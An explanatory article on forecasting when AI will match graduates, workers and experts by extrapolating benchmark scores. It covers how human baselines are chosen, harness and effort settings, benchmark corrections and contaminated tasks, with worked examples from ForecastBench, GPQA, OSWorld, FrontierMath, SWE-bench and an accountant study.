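# Forecasting when AI matches graduates and workers by extrapolating benchmark scores

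## What a forecast of human parity claims

A forecast of human parity is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do as well as some group of people on a set of tasks. Many of these forecasts come from extrapolation. The forecaster collects leading AI systems' scores from the past few years, works out how fast the scores are rising, and extends that trend until it reaches the human group's score. Forecasters have applied this method to exam questions, programming, office work and the prediction of world events.

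The public usually sees a forecast of human parity as one sentence, such as "AI will match the average graduate by 2028 at a tenth of the cost". To make that forecast, the forecaster chooses a benchmark, a series of scores, a human score, a rule for extending the series and a price. A different choice can move the date by years.

### The parts of the claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Without further argument, a forecast based on MMLU scores that AI will "match the average graduate" means only that it will match the average graduate's score on these questions.

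The scores normally come from frontier models, meaning models that were among the best available at release. Developers also keep releasing smaller, cheaper models that score lower, and including them would understate how fast the best models improve.

The human baseline is the score that a defined group of people gets on the same tasks as the AI under stated conditions. "Graduate" is too vague to define a group, since physics and history graduates will score differently on the same test. Both will also score higher with more time or a search engine. The choice of group greatly affects the date of parity. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places people and models on a common scale. It estimates that on technical and scientific benchmarks, frontier models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and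 domain experts in 2025. By that estimate, a claim in 2023 that AI had matched people would have been true of average humans but not of experts.

A model reaches parity when its score equals the chosen human baseline. The crossing date is the date a fitted trend reaches that baseline. Actual models can reach parity earlier or later, and the difference is the forecast's error.

Forecasters leave out price more often than any other part of a parity claim. A system that matches a worker's output at ten times the worker's wage has reached parity on the benchmark, but few employers would buy it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when AI systems will outperform human programmers, treats cost as a separate problem. It first projects a system that costs as much as a human coder, then considers how hard it would be to make that system 30 times faster and cheaper.

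The scores themselves come in several forms, and four of them turn up repeatedly in published forecasts:

- Percentage correct is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly.
- The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which judges rate the AI's work as good as or better than a person's.
- A capability score is a single number for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks.
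- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

What counts as human parity depends on the metric. For percentage correct, someone has to test people on the same questions. A win-or-tie rate already compares AI with a person, so forecasters commonly treat 50 percent as parity. A capability score can be compared with human ability only if someone also places people on the scale. A time horizon has no obvious human value, because a professional can work on a task for an hour or for a year. The forecaster must therefore decide what task length represents the job. The AI 2027 forecast first estimates what time horizon and reliability a superhuman coder would need, and then when the trend will reach that level.

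### The simplest calculation

If scores rise by the same number of points every year, the time left until parity is the remaining gap divided by the yearly gain:

years to parity = (human score − current score) / yearly gain

Suppose the best model scores 40, the human baseline is 70 and frontier scores have been rising by 20 points a year. At that rate, the 30-point gap would close in 30 / 20 = 1.5 years. The table shows how the forecast changes when one input changes. Its crossing dates assume the current score was measured in October 2026.

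| Current score | Human score | Yearly gain | Years to parity | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 20 | 1.5 | April 2028 |
| 40 | 55 | 20 | 0.75 | July 2027 |
| 40 | 70 | 15 | 2 | October 2028 |

If a model scores 40 now, lowering the human baseline from 70 to 55 halves the wait for parity. Human scores can differ by roughly that much between groups, or within the same group under different test conditions. At a gain of 20 points a year, each point of error in the human score moves the parity date by about 18 days, however far away parity is. The effect of an error in the yearly gain grows with the distance to parity. If the gain is 15 points a year instead of 20, parity comes half a year later when the gap is 30 points and a full year later when it is 60.

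One real example is ForecastBench, which tests how well AI models assign probabilities to future events. Its human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year.

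The formula gives 0.020 / 0.016, or 1.25 years, which is about May 2026 when counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues published a later date, November 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A line that improves by 0.016 a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026 passes through roughly 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was ahead of the trend. The formula gives an earlier date because it starts from the latest record and projects that lead forward, while a line fitted to the whole series does not.

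The benchmark also had a baseline for ordinary people, the median forecast of its public participants. It had ranked second a year earlier, behind only the superforecasters, but by October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd. AI had therefore already matched the public while parity with superforecasters was still a projection. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the baseline was a 2024 snapshot of people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their predictions. The two organizations mostly disagree about which human performance AI should be compared with.

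A straight line can predict parity too early on a percentage scale, because gains tend to shrink as a score nears its ceiling. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, against about 90 percent for human experts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). At that rate of about 14 points a year, a straight line through the two model scores would have put parity about three months away. Many later frontier models instead clustered in the high 80s. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-shaped curve to percentages.

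### Test scores, finished work and whole jobs

People who quote these forecasts often treat three claims as one: that AI will match people's test scores, that it will match the quality of their work on defined tasks, and that it will be able to replace them in a job. The second claim needs evidence beyond that for the first, and the third needs still more.

The narrowest claim is that the model matches the human group's score on the same items, however it earns the points. In ForecastBench, for example, half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and in one version of the test the models see the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 led the other models on those questions largely by copying that forecast. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the market's, with 26 of 122 answers exactly equal. The score was accurate, but it was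 little evidence of whether the model could forecast unaided.

Matching the quality of work is a stronger claim, because a finished report or spreadsheet is closer to what an employer pays for than a multiple-choice answer is. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has experts compare AI output with a professional's on the same assignment. *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027*, another LessWrong post, extrapolates the results and projects that experts would prefer the AI's work 95 percent of the time by late 2027. The trend is based on three frontier models, and the post calls the extrapolation highly uncertain. The title also claims more than GDPval measures, because each benchmark assignment comes with the goal stated and the materials attached. In a firm, someone has to decide that the work is worth doing, gather the materials and check the result.

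To replace a worker, AI must also do that surrounding work reliably and at an acceptable price, and the organisation must be willing to make the change. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter research tasks than the benchmark trends imply. He attributes part of the gap to benchmark designers favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, when real work is messier.

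Even a system that could do the whole job would not change employment on the day it appeared. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects the economy. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a firm around one.

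In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the RAND review summarises, the median respondent gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording, as researchers give different answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing. Still, a reader who applies the date for one claim to another could be wrong by decades even if the forecast itself is correct.

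### Why people extrapolate, and the alternatives

The argument for extrapolation is that it requires few assumptions about how intelligence works. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, explains the reasoning. The forecaster looks at how a quantity has grown recently, investigates the causes, and assumes that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle. In Epoch AI's view, AI improves mainly because developers use more and more computing power. Once more computing power starts to produce substantial progress on a task, adding more tends to produce further progress at a fairly predictable rate.

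Extrapolation requires a benchmark on which scores have already begun to rise, so it gives no date for a task on which every model still scores close to zero. Epoch AI also declines to predict when general intelligence will arrive in this way, because existing benchmarks may omit the human tasks that are hardest for AI.

Forecasting from first principles can address abilities that no current model has. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolating from past capabilities with reasoning about how difficult a task is in itself. To judge that difficulty, the forecaster considers what resources the human brain uses for the task, how much training data exists, and how hard it is to tell a model in training whether it has succeeded. But these inputs are much harder to measure than a test score.

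The other main alternative is to poll experts or a crowd whose members predict and bet on the outcome. The table draws on the RAND review. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND researchers checked and revised it.

| Method | Starting point | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Past scores, task lengths or computing power | Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | Assumes continuity, and the measure may miss the ability of interest |
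| First-principles models | The computation that human-level AI would need | Ajeya Cotra's median of about 2050 in her 2020 report, and about 2040 in her 2022 update | Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude |
| Expert surveys | The judgment of AI researchers | A median of 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey | Answers depend on wording, and experts have no track record on this question |
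| Crowd forecasts | Pooled predictions or bets | A median on the platform Metaculus of about 2070 in 2020 and 2033 in early 2026 | Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to distant ones |

The dates in the table are not comparable. Cotra estimated when AI that transforms the economy would arrive, the surveys asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, and Metaculus uses a less demanding definition of general AI than many researchers do.

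Sarma and colleagues see trend extrapolation's use of observable data as a strength, and they note that similar methods did reasonably well for computer chips. They add that forecasters can be more confident when several trends agree. Their main objection to forecasts of general AI is that none can be checked yet, so nobody knows which forecasters are well calibrated. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a crossing date on a named benchmark, because the date concerns a published score and often falls within a year or two, and anyone can check whether it came true. But a crossing date answers a much narrower question than the one most readers have in mind. When Sarma and colleagues rate the signals available to policymakers, they rate the growth of computing power high for robustness and specific dates for general AI low, whichever method produced the dates.

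## Choosing the human group and measuring its score

To forecast when AI will match people on a benchmark, a forecaster needs a human score to compare it with. Measuring a score for "the average graduate" means deciding which people to test, how much time and help to give them, and how to combine their results. Most forecasters take a human score from the paper that introduced the benchmark, or from a later table that copied it, instead of testing people themselves. Researchers measured those scores in very different ways.

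### Who took the test

People with the same level of education can get very different scores on the same questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which placed people and models on a common scale in its Rosetta Stone post, collected the published human scores for this test. In the original study, people who had or were working towards a PhD in the question's field scored 81.2 percent. People with or working towards PhDs in other fields scored 21.9 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, although they had an incentive to do well. "PhD-level" describes both groups, so a forecast that AI will reach "PhD level" on this test could refer to either score.

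"Average graduate" has the same ambiguity. For "average worker", the sensible group is usually people who do the task for a living, since an employer would give month-end accounts to an accountant.

Two human baselines for the same test can be far apart. For MMLU, a 57-subject exam, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5 percent, less than ten points above guessing. They estimated expert performance at 89.8 percent without having a group of experts sit the test. Where a subject's questions came from a real exam, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was about 87 percent for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such score, they made what they call an educated guess.

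No single person is likely to score 89.8 percent, because only one candidate in twenty beats the 95th percentile and the figure combines specialists from dozens of fields. GPT-3 passed the crowd workers in 2020. Both versions of OpenAI's o1 scored above 90 percent in results the company published in September 2024. A forecaster who changed only the human group would have moved the date of parity by up to four years.

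OSWorld is one of the few benchmarks whose human score comes from people close to graduates. It has 369 tasks on a real computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested computer science majors who had basic computer skills but had never used the software. The students completed 72.36 percent of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds per task. The best model at the time completed 12.24 percent.

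In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, against 72.4 percent for people. The human figure matches the students' score from 2024, so the people and the model probably did not face exactly the same tasks. The announcement also raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7 to 74.0 percent, because a new setting provided screenshots at their original resolution. That change moved the model from almost eight points below the students to slightly above them. The students' score also depended on the conditions, and people who used the software every day would presumably have done better. The bar for office workers should therefore be higher than the bar for students new to the software.

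### Testing a representative sample

The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) was designed to represent a country's adults, which samples of computer-science students or online crowd workers cannot do. It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The latest round tested 160,000 adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries in 2022 and 2023, according to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. The survey also records people's education, so it can supply a measured score for graduates. A separate score for graduates matters because literacy differs more by level of education than by age, according to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*.

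The AI scores that the OECD set beside this survey are much weaker evidence because no AI system took the test. Instead, according to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, 11 computer experts judged in 2021 whether AI could answer each question, and four specialists in mathematical reasoning later added ratings for numeracy. The OECD counted a question as solved if most experts said AI could solve it.

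| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by majority of experts | 80% | 66% |
| Average adults | 50% | 57% |
| Adults at proficiency Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
| Adults at proficiency Level 4 | 86% | 90% |

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concluded from these ratings that AI could outperform 90 percent of adults in literacy and between 57 and 88 percent in numeracy. The numeracy range is wide because five experts thought AI would fail most of the questions and five thought it would answer most of them, so a single vote often decided the result.

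The choice of group changes even a simple extrapolation of the literacy ratings. A similar panel in 2016 rated AI at 55 percent, so the rating rose by 5 points a year. AI was already past the average adult in 2016, and at that rate it would pass Level 4 adults early in 2022 and answer every question correctly in 2025. The experts expected full marks in both subjects by 2026. But these opinions predate ChatGPT's release and are now about five years old. A forecaster can still use PIAAC's human scores, but should replace the AI ratings with results from current models.

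The OECD has also run models on questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023) reports that on a set of mathematics tasks, GPT-3.5 answered 35 percent correctly in November 2022 and GPT-4 answered 40 percent in March 2023, while students averaged 51 percent. These are real test results, but the models are old and the human group is very different from graduates or workers.

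### Averages, top performers and teams

A human baseline is a single number that summarizes the test-takers' results. It can be their average score, which describes a typical member of the group. It can also be the score of the best person or of a team, but few employers could hire that level of performance at an ordinary wage. Published baselines include all three kinds, as the examples below from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection show.

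| Benchmark | People behind the score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | One computer-science PhD student | 40% |
| MATH | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | Crowd workers | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | A panel, with credit when at least two members solved part of a puzzle | 98% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Majority vote of five crowd workers | 95.6% |
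| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | All solutions found by teams drawn from 40 strong undergraduates and experts, with internet access | 35% |

Pooling answers raises a group's score without making anyone in it more able. Suppose five people each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority answer will be right about 94 percent of the time. A forecaster who takes 94 percent as the average person's score overestimates it by 14 percentage points. ForecastBench's public baseline is also a pooled score, because it is the median of many people's forecasts.

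The AI's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each. Its score rose to 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93 percent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. OpenAI used the 93 percent to place o1 among the top 500 students in the country, but the 74 percent is the fairer figure for comparison with an individual, because each student submitted only one set of answers.

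Time, tools and pay can affect the human score as much as the choice of statistic. The FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours and could search the internet. A crowd worker who earns a fixed sum per question has little reason to spend half an hour on one. If the forecast is about professionals at work, the people tested should have the time, software and reference material they would have at work, and a reason to try.

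### How selecting questions changes the human score

Benchmark creators often drop questions after seeing how people answer them, which can distort the human scores. The GPQA team began with a larger pool of questions than it kept and asked experts to answer them. According to the team's post on an NYU website, experts agreed with the question's author about 65 percent of the time across the whole pool. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert afterwards described having made a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the rate to about 74 percent.

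GPQA Diamond is a subset of that pool that favours questions experts answered correctly and outsiders answered incorrectly. This is a reasonable way to find sound, hard questions, since an expert's agreement suggests that the official answer is right. But using the same people's answers as the human baseline is a problem.

Choosing questions because experts got them right and outsiders got them wrong makes experts look better than they are and outsiders look worse. Suppose every expert has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly. If the team keeps only the questions that one expert got right, that expert scores 100 percent on the selected set, while a second expert would still average 70 percent. Now suppose three outsiders guess at random among four options, and the team keeps only the questions that at most one of them got right. Their average score falls from 25 to about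 17 percent, though their knowledge hasn't changed.

The published scores fit that pattern. The outsiders scored 21.9 percent, which is below the rate for guessing. OpenAI later recruited PhD-level experts who had played no part in choosing the questions, and they scored 69.7 percent, 11.5 points below the original group. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may also have differed in knowledge, effort or time.

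OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 was the first model to beat human experts on GPQA Diamond. It scored 77.3 percent, between two expert baselines of 69.7 and 81.2 percent. The experts OpenAI recruited are the better comparison, because neither they nor the model had influenced which questions were in the test. Readers can easily pick up the wrong figure, because sources disagree about which group scored 69.7 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page attributes that score to the original paper, while the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab attributes it to OpenAI's recruits. The Policy Lab's attribution fits OpenAI's announcement, since o1 could not have beaten experts who scored 81.2 percent.

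### What to look for in a published baseline

Wei and colleagues examined this problem across the field in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they found that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They recommend that researchers follow a checklist when reporting a human baseline.

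Another checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Its items on human baselines apply equally well to office work or exams. It asks developers to report:

- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them;
- the human result, with a reason if the statistic is neither the mean nor the one used for the model;
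- any differences between the test that people took and the one the AI took;
- the conditions of the human test, including the resources that participants could use;
- if there is no human baseline, why not, and what else the reader can compare the AI's score with.

MMLU's expert score fails the first item because it has no participants. The human score in OpenAI's OSWorld comparison is doubtful on the third because it seems to come from an earlier version of the tasks. Developers' own reports often have such gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 with the STREAM standard, which includes human baselines as one part. The reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and all three omitted a few entirely.

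### Twelve accountants against Claude Opus 5

Few studies give paid professionals and AI models the same office tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes one that Mercor published on 1 October 2026. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked through four scenarios based on the month-end close, when a company's accountants check and complete the month's records. In each scenario they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Graders scored the table using a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria.

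The accountants averaged about 37 percent without AI, with scores ranging from 0 to about 90 percent. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but a human partner could not have improved on the model's perfect scores.

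Twenty perfect attempts are strong evidence of a high success rate, but not of a perfect one. If the attempts were independent, a model that failed 14 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 20. The attempts also cover only four scenarios, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on a fifth than attempts at 20 different tasks would be.

Claude cost $0.21 for each criterion it met. The accountants cost $10.35, or 49 times as much, based on the median wage of an American accountant. Part of that gap reflects the accountants' low scores, because Mercor divided the cost of their time by the number of criteria they met. If they had met every criterion in the same number of hours, the figure would have been roughly $3.80, still about 18 times Claude's.

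Mercor's result is not a measure of how well accountants do their jobs. The tasks are simplified versions of those in the benchmark *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the full tasks and planted traps in the files, such as documents that contradict each other. According to Barton, the tasks were meant to defeat AI models, and their difficulties build on one another, so missing one number can ruin a score. Accountants at work often have a colleague to ask or a reviewer to catch mistakes. Participants had neither, and they had never seen the company before.

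These conditions made the test harder for people. The test also focused on close reading and following instructions exactly, which Barton calls the skills models are best at. It left out talking to clients, working out what to ask, and knowing a company's habits from years of service. Barton says the results do not mean accountants can be replaced.

The accountants' 37 percent cannot serve as the human bar for model scores on the full tasks, because the accountants did easier versions. On the full tasks, the best model in the July 2026 paper, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria. No model completed more than 2.6 percent of the tasks flawlessly in all eight attempts. The leaderboard on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* page has since shown a top score of 71.5 percent, but it lists 100 tasks, while the paper has 160.

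Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject. BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace* calls it a "training-data giant", and Mercor's website offers data and human experts to AI developers. Barton argues at the end that new benchmarks should move towards tasks that people cannot do alone, and Mercor could sell material of that kind. This does not make the scores wrong, and Barton discusses most of the study's limits openly, but it is a good reason for another group to repeat the test with more accountants and with ordinary tasks not designed as traps.

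### How the choice of bar moves the date

Mercor also ran older models on the same four scenarios, so its results can show how the choice of human score changes the crossing date. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored near zero. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in the spring of 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69 percent that August. A straight line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 rises by about 4.6 percentage points a month.

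At least four figures could serve as the human score. Before the study, the task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30 percent and a mid-level one to score 55 percent. The other two figures are the measured average of 37 percent and the best human result of about 90 percent. The last column gives the latest date by which a model in the study had passed each score.

| Human bar | Score | Date on the straight line | Passed by |
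|---|---|---|---|
| Junior accountant, as expected | 30% | November 2024 | Spring 2025 (o3) |
| Average of the 12 accountants | 37% | January 2025 | Spring 2025 (o3) |
| Mid-level accountant, as expected | 55% | May 2025 | August 2025 (GPT-5) |
| Best human result | 90% | December 2025 | July 2026 (Claude Opus 5) |

With the same tasks and models, the date when the line reaches the bar moves by 13 months between the lowest bar and the highest. The 90 percent may be one person's best attempt at one scenario, so it's possible that no participant averaged that much across all four. A claim that AI "beats the best accountant" would then rest on a harder test than the wording suggests.

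The groups' labels are at least as uncertain as their scores. Barton calls the participants junior accountants, yet they held licences and had worked for more than five years on average. They scored 37 percent, between what the task authors had expected from a junior and from a mid-level accountant. An employer might reasonably call the same 12 people experienced staff, which would make the headline sound much more dramatic.

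Testing only 12 accountants also makes the group's mean score uncertain. If, for illustration, their average scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean would run from about 24 to 50 percent. At 4.6 points a month, that is nearly three months either side of the January 2025 date. Mercor could reduce this error by hiring more accountants, but the forecaster would still have to choose, before fitting any trend, whether to compare AI with a junior accountant, an experienced one or the best one available. If the claim doesn't specify the group, the forecaster should publish dates for more than one.

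## Choosing benchmarks and preparing the scores

After choosing a human score, the forecaster needs a series of AI scores to compare with it. Differences between the scores in that series should come only from differences between the models. A usable series therefore follows five rules:

- Every model attempts the same tasks.
- Every model's answers get their score in the same way.
- The models run under comparable spending limits and in comparable harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test: its tools, memory, prompts and limits.
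- The series contains only frontier models.
- Each score carries the model's release date.

Changes to a benchmark's tasks and scoring can make a better model look worse. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. Six months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new flagship model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a new version of the benchmark. For this test, OpenAI ran only the tasks that work without internet access and gave partial credit. The new model did better than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 percent on the same test, but a line through the 75.0 and 72.6 percent scores would slope downwards.

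Including small models can distort the trend even more. For ARC-AGI-2, the second puzzle set from a nonprofit that tests AI reasoning, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 92.5 percent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and 10.3 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models, on 21 July. Many forecasters avoid this problem by keeping only models that set a record, but this slightly favours lucky runs, especially on short benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total.

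The release date matters because evaluators often test models long after release. If Epoch AI tests a model in June 2026 that was released in December 2025, the score still belongs at December. Plotting it at June would make it look as if AI reached that score six months later than it did.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, both published on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

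The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. These features mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none".

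The 62.7 percent score belongs in the trend because ARC Prize tested the earlier models without the provider's memory features. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent in July, so the gain is 32.5 points in about six weeks. Using 99.9 percent instead would make the gain 69.7 points, and more than half of it would come from the change of harness.

It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Opus 5, and disclosed in a footnote that the harnesses differed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. ARC Prize's results page also lists all three models in one column without naming the harness.

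There is a reasonable case for using the higher score. OpenAI argues in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its settings match those in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so they better reflect what customers get. A forecaster who cares about that can build a second series, but every model in it needs equivalent features. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with these settings in July, and its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. That result is not directly comparable to Astra's 99.9 percent, because OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize used hidden ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones.

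A series based on the best available harness might also look very different. The Strands Agents project, which develops an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95 percent in the project's own harness. If that is true, a model from July could already reach the ceiling, and the second series would show almost no gain from Astra. Some harnesses also contain a lot of human problem-solving. According to the technology site The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's makers knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

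Effort settings and spending need the same care. Astra's score in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that Opus 5 was tested only at high effort because time was short. Astra scored 54.8 percent at high effort, and using that score would reduce its gain over Opus 5 from 32.5 to 24.6 points, although the two companies may define "high" differently. ARC Prize's testing policy also limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run in its report cost more than $17,000, so a forecaster who applied the limit strictly would have no Astra score.

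### When the benchmark itself changes

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The 43 hardest make up Tier 4.

Scores from before and after the correction do not belong on one trend line, because the same model scores differently on each version. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 17 percent on the old Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32 percent on the corrected one, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected set in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

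| Series | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old score joined to new score | 17% | 88% | 11.8 points |
| Corrected version only | 32% | 88% | 9.3 points |

The joined series is about a quarter too steep. Adding a fixed number of points to the old scores would not fix this, because the correction raised some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2 gained 15 points. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consulting agency's blog post that relies partly on secondary leaderboards, reports a gain of about 37 points for GPT-5.5. Stronger models probably gained more because they had been solving more of the problems whose official answers were wrong.

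Epoch AI says models ranked similarly on both versions, so the old scores still gave some indication of which models were better. A trend should include only models that Epoch AI has tested on the corrected version. Aggregators sometimes mix the versions. LLM Reference, for example, ranks GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6 percent on the old version just below a Qwen model's 46.3 percent on the corrected one, though Digital Applied gives GPT-5.5 Pro 78 percent on the corrected version.

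### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The old Tier 4 had 50 problems, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of them. If each of those errors caused the benchmark to reject the right answer, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62 percent. A forecast that extended the old trend to 90 percent would then have predicted a score that correct answers could not earn.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, had the same problem. It has 500 tasks based on real bugs and feature requests in open-source software. A model proposes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 percent of these tasks had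 serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features it left out.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent. If a model could not solve any of those without inside knowledge, its score could be at most 83.6 percent. The record had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before the audit. Extending that trend in a straight line would put the record at 90 percent about nine months later, but under that assumption a model without inside knowledge could not score that high. Human programmers would lose points on the same faulty tests, so a forecaster who assumes that experts score 95 percent is using a threshold that neither people nor models can reach.

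Models can score above such a ceiling if the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each reproduced the original fix or the exact task description for some tasks. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, about as much as the top score had risen in six months.

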